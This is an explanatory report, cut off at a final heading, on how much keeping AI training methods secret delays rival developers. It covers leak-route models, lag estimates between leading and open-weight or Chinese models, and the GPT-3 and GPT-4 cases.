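# How long withholding training methods delays their spread to other AI developers

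## What secrecy about a training method can and cannot delay

A training method is everything a developer needs to produce an AI model, except the finished model itself: the network's architecture, the preparation of the data, the optimisation settings, the set-up for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the order of the steps. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used to publish much of this and now publish little, partly for commercial advantage and partly for safety. If other developers need longer to build an equally capable model, researchers have more time to learn how to control such models, and governments have more time to prepare for them. How much longer is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because developers can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

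### Methods, weights and access

Training starts from a network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are random. The developer runs a huge body of text through the network and adjusts the weights, step after step, so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This is pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems with checkable solutions. There are choices to make at every point. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, collect dozens of them: how to filter and deduplicate the text, how to store numbers at lower precision without the run becoming unstable, how to divide a fixed budget of compute (processing power) between a larger model and more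 data. Some of these fit into a sentence, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. (Their term, "algorithmic insights", covers slightly different ground from "training method": it takes in tricks for running a finished model cheaply and leaves out raw datasets.)

Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model the same day without knowing how it was trained. A training method alone gives them nothing to run and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, they can do little with it without enough compute, data and engineering talent. But a method stays useful from one model to the next. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. Someone who had obtained that technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained from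 then on.

Weights are also easier to guard than methods, because a company can keep the file that contains them on a few servers. A method is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and its most valuable parts are not necessarily the hardest to steal. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

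Developers also differ in how much access they give outsiders. A chatbot customer can question the model but has neither its weights nor its training method. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and learn some of the method by studying them, but the developer may still withhold part of it. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that such developers often hide the mix of training data. A company can also keep a model entirely in-house, so that outsiders have no access to it and may not know it exists.

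### Lag and delay

The capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another reaching the same level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling study of agreements to restrain AI development, calls much the same thing "calendar lag" and separates it from "catch-up time", which is how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The two can differ. A follower (a developer that reaches a capability after another has shown it) may have a calendar lag of eight months but need only five to reach the leader's current level, if it learns from the leader as it goes.

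The delay due to secrecy is the part of the capability lag that would vanish if the leader had published its method at once. Written as a difference:

delay due to secrecy = time to parity with the method withheld − time to parity with the method published

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower takes ten months to match a model whose method the leader kept secret, and would have taken eight with the paper in hand. The capability lag is ten months, and the delay due to secrecy is two. Both times should be measured to the level the leader had reached at the start, not to its current level, because publication can speed up the leader as well. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models innovation races, predicts this speedup because everyone can make small improvements to the best solution when they can see it, whereas under secrecy outsiders have to surpass a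 frontier they cannot observe.

Only one of the two times in the formula can be observed, since the leader either publishes or does not, so the other has to be estimated. The whole lag can't simply be attributed to secrecy, because a follower badly short of compute would stay behind even if every method were published. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much compute matters. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, to its training compute, release period and developer. The developer's effect, or "secret sauce", is the extra performance a company gets out of the same compute. It accounts for 14–18% of the differences in performance, but at the frontier compute explains 80–90%. The compute behind the top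 models grew nearly 5,000-fold over those years, while progress shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

This study bears only indirectly on secrecy. Its figure for the frontier comes from breaking down the best scores at the start and end of the period, not from comparing two laboratories in the same month. The developer effect is also constant for each company throughout the period, so the effect of a technique that one company had to itself for half a year would fall largely in the unexplained remainder, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. The constant also includes engineering skill, some of which could not be passed on in a paper. The study therefore gives strong evidence that lag and delay are different quantities, but only weak evidence of how long the delay is.

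### The four stages of catching up

To match a leader, a follower has to learn that the result is possible, work out how to achieve it, assemble the compute and data, and run the training.

Other developers usually learn that something is possible without any effort, because a release shows that it can be done even if it doesn't show how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too, so they work hard to reimplement it. Keeping the method secret does not prevent this, but hiding the result does for as long as it stays hidden. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. They think competition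 has since made such long periods of secrecy hard to sustain, though a company that pulled well ahead of its rivals could sustain them again.

Secrecy about a training method mainly delays the stage in which other developers work out how to reproduce it. The length of the delay depends on how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's behaviour, while any user can notice that a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Publication would not eliminate this stage, because a follower would still have to get the method running on its own machines, and practitioners have know-how that papers do not convey. For a sense of scale, Buck, who drafted the Redwood post, guesses that private information from inside an AI company is worth about as much to him as seeing semi-public information 2.5 months early. The staff he asked at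 such companies had a similar median view. But he was judging information by its use for making AI go well, and he hears a good deal of industry gossip, so his guess is at most a hint about what a rival developer lacks.

Assembling compute and data depends mostly on money, chips and contracts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and no published paper would change that. Secrecy still affects this stage, however, because a better method needs less compute for the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a follower whose methods were sixteen months out of date would need four times the compute. Working out a method also takes compute,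 and MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more of it for experiments than for their final training runs.

In Epoch AI's illustration, even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

### How a secret stops mattering

The delay that a withheld method imposes on a follower can end in several ways. The follower's own researchers may rediscover the method independently. Buck and Anders say that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between model size and data, before DeepMind published them. Another developer or an academic group may publish the method. Staff may take what they know to a new employer, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. The follower may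 train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation and transfers some of the capability without the method. Or someone may steal the method by breaking into computers or recruiting an insider.

These routes run side by side, and the follower needs only one of them to come through. Economists have a simple model for this kind of situation, the patent race, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces to Loury (1979) and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). Each competing firm makes its discovery after a random, exponentially distributed time, and the average time falls as the firm invests more. "Exponential" means that the chance of success in the coming week is the same every week, however long the wait has already been. A route with an average wait of 12 months then has a rate of 1/12 per month. If the routes are independent their rates add up, and the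 expected wait for whichever comes first is one divided by the total:

expected wait = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ)

where m₁ to mₙ are the average waits of the separate routes. Each route's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, a result that *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out for competing firms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that independent rediscovery would take 12 months on average, publication by someone else also 12, and the departure of a knowledgeable employee 6. The expected wait for the first of these is 1/(1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6) = 3 months. This is half the average wait for the employee's departure alone, because when the employee stays a long time, one of the other two often happens first.

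| Routes still open (average wait in months) | Total rate per month | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery (12), publication (12), departing staff (6) | 4/12 | 3 months |
| Rediscovery (12), publication (12) | 2/12 | 6 months |
| Publication (12), departing staff (6) | 3/12 | 4 months |
| Departing staff (6) | 2/12 | 6 months |

Preventing departures, the fastest route, doubles the average wait from three months to six, while closing either rediscovery or publication adds only one month. A leading developer that couldn't prevent departures would have to stop both rediscovery and publication to get the same six months, and it controls neither. The delay can vary widely around these averages. With all three routes open, there is a 50% chance that the method gets out within about 2.1 months and a 14% chance that it stays secret for six.

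The wait for the method is still not the delay due to secrecy, since a follower can buy chips while it puzzles. If the compute is ready and only the method is missing, an expected wait of three months is an expected delay of three months. If the follower needs six months to assemble its compute anyway, the wait costs it something only when it runs past six months, and the expected delay falls to 3 × e⁻², about 0.4 months, or 12 days. The same secret, equally well kept, then has almost no effect. (Both figures assume that the follower can use the method the moment it arrives.)

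### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes constant rates, but real rates change. Research accumulates, so a team that has worked on a problem for ten months is normally closer to solving it than a team that began yesterday. A striking release attracts money and people, which raises the rate of rediscovery from then on. The leak rate depends on how many people know the secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which models how insiders expose secrets, puts the yearly rate at 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of insiders and p is the chance that any one of them leaks the secret in a year. If p is 1%, an invented figure, ten insiders keep a secret for about ten years on average and a hundred keep it for about 19 months. In *Correction*, a note on that paper, Grimes (2016) limits its simple exponential form to cases where the rate is constant, such as when the group of insiders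 is fixed. If the group grows, the calculation has to add up the changing rate over time.

The assumption that the routes are independent is harder to defend. Researchers who leave together may found a competitor and also publish the method, so one event opens two routes and closing only one gains little. A follower that loses access to a leader's outputs can also move its distillation staff to rediscovery, and in that case closing the first route speeds up the second. Past leaks cannot show how much this dependence matters because they reveal only which route came first. *Understanding competing risks*, a paper on the statistics of such data, notes that the dependence between the times each route would have taken cannot generally be determined from them.

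The formula also assumes that the follower gets the whole method at once. If the method comes in two parts that reach the follower independently, each after three months on average, the expected wait for both is 4.5 months. For three parts, it is 5.5 months. Compartmentalisation, the practice of letting each employee see only a portion of the method, lengthens the wait in this way, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting such knowledge. Its effect is limited because the follower may never need this particular method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) grants that a frontier company can slow the others down by keeping its innovations from spreading, but argues that followers keep gaining in the long run as long as shared progress across the field does not stop completely.

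## How far followers trail the leading models

Published estimates of the capability lag range from about three to about ten months. The lag has varied over time, but much of the difference between estimates comes from how researchers measure it: which follower they compare with the leaders, which tests they use, and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

Epoch AI, which has the longest data series, compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download, and Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests on one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. An informal analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, separates those with public questions from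 those with private ones.

| Estimate | Followers | Lag | When a follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | 3 months | Difference in scores not statistically significant |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Leader not significantly better |
| Same data, strict rule | Same | 6 months | Follower's score is higher |
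| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Scores within one point |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Position against a fitted trend |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | Open-weight models | 4–6 months | Follower passes the same score |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | Open-weight models | 8–10 months | Follower passes the same score |

### Reading a lag off a chart

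On a chart of every model's score against its release date, one line can be drawn through the best closed models so far and another through the best open ones. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in points. The horizontal distance at a given score is the lag, which is the number of months between closed models reaching that score and open models matching it.

Epoch AI's scores come from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI finds, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, against about 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (The index is recalculated as new results come in, so a model's score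 can differ by two points or so from one Epoch AI page to another.)

For example, the open-weight model Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. That was about 5 points below the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The first closed model to beat 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 with a score of 158.6, so Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 months. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year gives about the same lag.

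The two calculations give different lags for Epoch AI's average. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of about 7 months, but Epoch AI reports 4 months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for calling two models equal. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, Kimi K3 has almost certainly caught up with GPT-5.4 Pro as well, since only 1.2 points separate them and their error ranges overlap widely. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April with a score 4.4 points higher. If Kimi K3 has not caught up with that model too, its lag falls from 4.4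 months to 2.8.

When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. That is still about a month shorter than the 8-point gap implies at 14 points a year, but the difference is within the margin of error. The gap's 90% confidence interval is 7 to 11 points, which converts to 6 to 9.4 months. The conversion is also approximate because the leaders' scores rise in jumps rather than at a steady rate.

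The 5% rule is a reasonable way to determine how recently the leaders had no demonstrable lead. But it always errs in the follower's favour, and noisier scores make the measured lag shorter. Six months is a better estimate, from the same data, of how far behind the open models probably were.

### Has the lag changed?

Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about a year in 2024. DeepSeek-V2, a model from that period, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. The October 2025 figure of three months is an average over the period since January 2023, including times when the gap closed completely, so it does not necessarily mean that the lag has shrunk that much since 2024. In the summer of 2024, for instance, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

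The rise from three months to four is too small to be evidence of a widening gap. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also calculated the two estimates differently, averaging the lag over score levels in October and over days in the later estimate.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. A gap of 7 points is a lag of 14 months when the leaders gain 6 points a year, but only 6 months when they gain 14 points a year. The lag can therefore more than halve while the gap in ability stays the same, which matters when comparing 2024 with 2026.

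Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the leading models by an average of seven months since 2023. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point, and even this small allowance can shorten the measured lag. Based on scores as of September 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of OpenAI's o3 in November 2025, less than seven months after o3's release. The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

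The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, partly because the rule is stricter and partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open models in the early years. From mid-2024 on, restricting the comparison to Chinese open models makes little difference.

All these figures measure how long ago the leading models passed the level that followers have now reached. Nobody can know how long today's leader will stay ahead until a follower catches up. By mid-August 2026, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5 Pro's score, so that lag was already almost four months and still growing.

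### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Based on the scores in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5 and estimated that it trailed the leading models by about eight months.

CAISI's scoring borrows from item response theory, a method for marking exams. If one student answers easy questions and another hard ones, their percentages aren't comparable, so the method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

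p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves the task half the time. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, then rescales the abilities so that 200 points triple the odds of success.

On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To convert scores into months, CAISI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best American models over time and another to those of the best Chinese models, then measured the gap between the lines. The analysis used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

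The detailed comparison uses nine benchmarks in five subjects, and V4 Pro's results are very uneven. On three mathematics competitions it scored 96–97%, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 each time. It fell well behind on three other tests:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
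| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The three tests in the table carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics competitions together carry a fifth. Each subject counts for a fifth of the score, split equally among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, software engineering has two, and mathematics has three. CAISI developed two of the three tests in the table, and outsiders cannot check PortBench because it is not public. V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

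The statistical model also simplifies by giving each system a single ability score and assuming that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. A system that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking is rated moderately good at everything, so "eight months behind" is an average across subjects in which the lag may differ widely.

However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model itself on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on one of the science benchmarks, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores.

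The best support for CAISI's placement of V4 Pro just below GPT-5 comes from Epoch AI's separately calculated index, where V4 Pro scores 149.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. Much of the apparent conflict between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch AI's estimate of four months therefore comes from how they measure the lag. Epoch AI measures from the best open-weight model available, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost two points higher. Epoch AI also allows for noise, and both choices shorten its estimate.

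### Public and private benchmarks

DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's differ mainly because they come from different tests. When a benchmark's questions are public rather than private, a developer can more easily train its model on them, deliberately or because they turn up in text collected from the internet. It can also more easily train the model on similar problems and keep whatever changes raise the score.

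The analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, measures the time between the first closed model to pass a score threshold and the first open one. Each benchmark has a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. From about 110 such intervals, the analysis finds that by spring 2026 open models trailed by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025 and have grown since.

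The trend is more credible because it appears in two separate sets of benchmarks. The size of the difference is less certain. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through the companies' own servers when their models are tested, so neither benchmark is fully private. If closed models benefited from this, the lag measured on private benchmarks is overstated. It would also be overstated if the hosting services that testers used to run open models made them perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting V4 Pro itself, and still found a lag of eight months.

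The gap may be wider in practical work than on any benchmark, because developers train on tasks that are easy to grade automatically and the large closed companies have more feedback from real customers. Nobody has measured how many months followers trail in practical work.

### The newest figures

Reports from the second half of 2026 conflict. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek's gap with US rivals on the LiveBench benchmark shrank from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and then 3%. The newest DeepSeek model scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Converting that difference into a time lag would require knowing when a leading model first scored 81.1, and a single benchmark is a weak measure of general ability.

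*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article from late 2026, reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. These numbers are second-hand and come without their methods, so they show at most that estimates were still in the familiar range.

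Rankings go out of date even faster. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released several stronger models.

### Why the lag is not the delay due to secrecy

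Many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leading companies' compute, so their lag is longer than the delay caused by secrecy alone. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying the leaders' innovations could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because the leaders also benefit from what followers publish. It tentatively attributes the fairly steady lag to a compute gap that has also changed little.

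The reported reasons the gap widened in late 2026 fit this view, because neither involves a leading developer publishing less about its methods. Tom's Hardware mentions stronger defences against distillation and tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which allegedly forced Zhipu AI to postpone releases.

Some evidence also suggests that followers use their compute well. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about a seventh of the compute used for GPT-5, and V4 Pro achieved a nearly equal score eight and a half months later. On the trend from the previous section, in which better methods halve the compute required every eight months, it would have needed about half as much compute as GPT-5. A developer missing the crucial methods should need more than the trend predicts. The comparison is shaky, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative and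 V4 Pro may owe some of its ability to other companies' models. Still, it is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek is held back mainly by not knowing the leaders' methods.

Differences in compute cannot fully explain why some developers trail the leaders. Export controls don't restrict the American companies xAI and Meta, yet the models they released in August 2026, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2, were both about six months behind the leaders in Epoch AI's index and scored below Kimi K3. An earlier xAI model, Grok 4, scored three points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later, even though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute. The leaders' unpublished methods could help explain the gap, as could better data and practical skill that a paper would not pass on.

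Tuning for benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter than it is, because it raises a follower's scores more than its real ability. This is a reason to trust the private figure over the public one. Distillation does raise real ability, so a follower that relies on it may catch up in a few months while the method remains secret. A short lag therefore doesn't prove that the method has spread.

Release dates hide part of the lag as well. A leader may use a model internally for months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and o1, and a follower may do the same for a shorter time. Counting from when each model was finished gives

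true lag = measured lag + leader's months of internal use − follower's months of internal use

If two equally good models come out eight months apart, and the leader held its model back for five months while the follower waited one, the true lag is twelve months. Some models never come out at all. Epoch AI can only score those with enough public results, and it warns that the leading companies do not always release their best. If such a model is ahead of everything on the chart, the measured frontier is too low and the lag too short. (For particular skills, such as hacking, the lag can also differ from the general one.)

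The figures still give a rough upper limit on how much secrecy adds to the lag after a model's release. Suppose the lag is six to ten months. If the leader had published its method on release day, a follower starting a new training run would still have needed about three months to complete it, according to Epoch AI's illustration. Publication could have saved the follower at most three to seven months, and less if it was short of chips. If the leader had published as soon as it finished the model, the follower could also have saved the months between then and the release.

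## GPT-3 and GPT-4: one method published, the next withheld

OpenAI published most of the method behind GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but very little about how it trained GPT-4, released in 2023. Both times, about a year passed before another company released a comparable model. The two cases differ in much more than secrecy, so the similar delays don't show that withholding the method gained OpenAI no time.

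### GPT-3: a public method and private weights

In January 2020 OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that a language model's errors fall predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters (the individual weights). In May it published the paper on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that applied those laws. The paper described the architecture and the main training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights, so customers could use the model only through an online service. It also withheld the software that had spread the training over many chips. Nvidia later helped to fill that gap with an open-source tool, Megatron-LM.

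Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied in 2022 how long other developers took to build a model similar to GPT-3. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if its developer had trained it to predict text, using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations for the training (about a third of GPT-3's total) and roughly enough data to follow the scaling laws. He left out sparse models, which use only part of their network for each word. To find candidates, he filtered an existing database of AI models, checked the results by hand and added models that other researchers suggested. He then examined nine cases in detail, including two projects that had not produced a GPT-3-like model.

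The first GPT-3-like model from another developer was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. Eight more followed over the next year, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, and offered its weights to researchers on request.

These dates depend on what counts as a match. Cottier's compute threshold is only a proxy for ability. He judged OPT-175B about as good as GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, but in January 2023 he added that it was very likely much weaker overall. Release dates also make the fastest follower look slower than it was. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which Cottier rates above GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year.

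Cottier found that compute was the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3. A GPT-3-like model took roughly $1–10 million of compute, and he estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (90% interval: 64% to 98%). EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to copy GPT-3, received free computing from a cloud company, but not enough. Its best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed much worse.

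Cottier ranks expertise second, by which he means the engineering skill needed to run one training job across many chips and diagnose problems. This skill was scarcer than the salary figures suggest. Almost all the successful teams had at least ten people and worked at AI laboratories. He thinks the ability to discover new methods mattered less. But OpenAI had already published the main ideas, so his ranking cannot show how large an obstacle the method would have been if OpenAI had kept it secret.

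### If OpenAI had not published

Cottier estimates that, without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another six months would have passed before anyone else made an equivalent discovery, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

Some evidence suggests that others were close behind. DeepMind had begun scaling up its own language models before GPT-3 became public, according to Geoffrey Irving, who worked on them. People at OpenAI worried that someone else would publish first. Cottier also notes that a developer with a model the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, might just have managed to build an equivalent of GPT-3 in the four months after the scaling laws came out. (That developer would have been applying OpenAI's published finding, though, so it would not have been an independent rediscovery.)

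There is stronger evidence that the GPT-3 paper spurred other developers. Irving also told Cottier that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an extra push to build larger models. No other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year, which is more than enough time to build one, so most of the projects probably began after OpenAI's paper. A rival with a nearly finished equivalent in May 2020 might have held it back to add something new, but Cottier would expect this to take less than six months, and no such paper appeared in that time. GPT-3 was also well ahead of the trend in training compute.

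To put a number on this, Cottier first asked when the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. Extrapolating the average growth in training compute gives a date 25 months after the actual one. But ambitious models often used ten times the average, and by that standard GPT-3 was only 2 months early. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought it had moved other developers forward by about 12 months. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

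0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months early

He then cut the figure to six months, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 had been impressive but not surprising. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans.

Cottier uses the same six months as his estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models, so the two figures do not confirm each other. The estimate also depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement.

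OpenAI might have gained six months by hiding GPT-3 altogether. Cottier could not separate the paper's influence from that of publicity or inside information. A company that sells access to a model and withholds only the method still shows its rivals that such a model can be built, so on this estimate it should expect to gain less than six months. For GPT-3 the gain might have been much smaller, because the main lesson was that the same kind of model worked far better when it was much larger.

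### Publishing late

A developer can also publish its method after a delay. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, so OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did. The dates for Gopher are more certain. DeepMind trained it in November and December 2020 and published the paper in December 2021, nine months later than necessary if we allow the same three months.

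A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper, and linked the delay to concerns about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving said DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and weights to limit the spread of something that could cause harm, and Cottier speculates that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

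How much a delay gains depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose that they rediscover the method at a constant rate, taking *m* months on average. A developer that plans to publish after *T* months can then expect to have the method to itself for

expected time alone = m × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If rivals would need six months on average to find the method themselves (*m* = 6), a four-month delay in publishing gives the developer an average lead of 2.9 months, a nine-month delay gives 4.7, and never publishing gives six. The four-month delay therefore gives almost half the lead of permanent secrecy, and the field still gets the paper. If rivals would need 18 months on average, a four-month delay gives 3.6 months and permanent secrecy gives 18, so publishing after four months gives up most of the possible lead.

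No other developer published an equivalent of GPT-3 during OpenAI's four-month delay, so the method stayed private throughout. Each month of DeepMind's nine-month delay probably mattered less, because other developers already had the GPT-3 paper and lacked only what DeepMind had learned since. Cottier still thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

OpenAI also tried to limit publicity for the GPT-3 paper. It wrote the paper to avoid hype and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Then, in mid-July, early users outside OpenAI posted demonstrations of the model writing working code, and searches peaked within two weeks.

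### GPT-4: what OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. On its launch page, OpenAI says it spent six of those months making the model more factual, easier to steer and better at refusing harmful requests. Much of the delay therefore went into finishing the product, but it also meant that rivals had to wait longer to see what GPT-4 could do.

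OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to about a hundred pages, most of them on the model's abilities and risks. It says that GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It contains "no further details" about the architecture, model size, hardware, compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

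OpenAI did share one result that was useful to competitors. Soon after the training run began, it predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It did so by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here *C* is the compute, *a* and *b* describe how the loss falls as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The prediction was accurate. Even without knowing OpenAI's settings, another developer could conclude that a much larger model would still improve predictably.

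OpenAI withheld the rest mainly because of competition. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the company did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly, and that safety would become important later, as models grew more capable of harm (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He made the same distinction in an interview with The Verge, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong." He accepted that more people studying such models would help in developing safeguards, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some research institutions access.

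Outsiders suggested that OpenAI also feared copyright claims if it published a list of its training data. Sutskever replied that training data is a form of technology and that the company withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

OpenAI had also considered how launching GPT-4 might speed up other developers. It hired forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce this acceleration. But OpenAI had learned from recent launches that a quiet approach has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It expected GPT-4's main international effect to be greater demand for competing products in other countries, which keeping the method secret would not prevent.

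### How long GPT-4 stayed ahead

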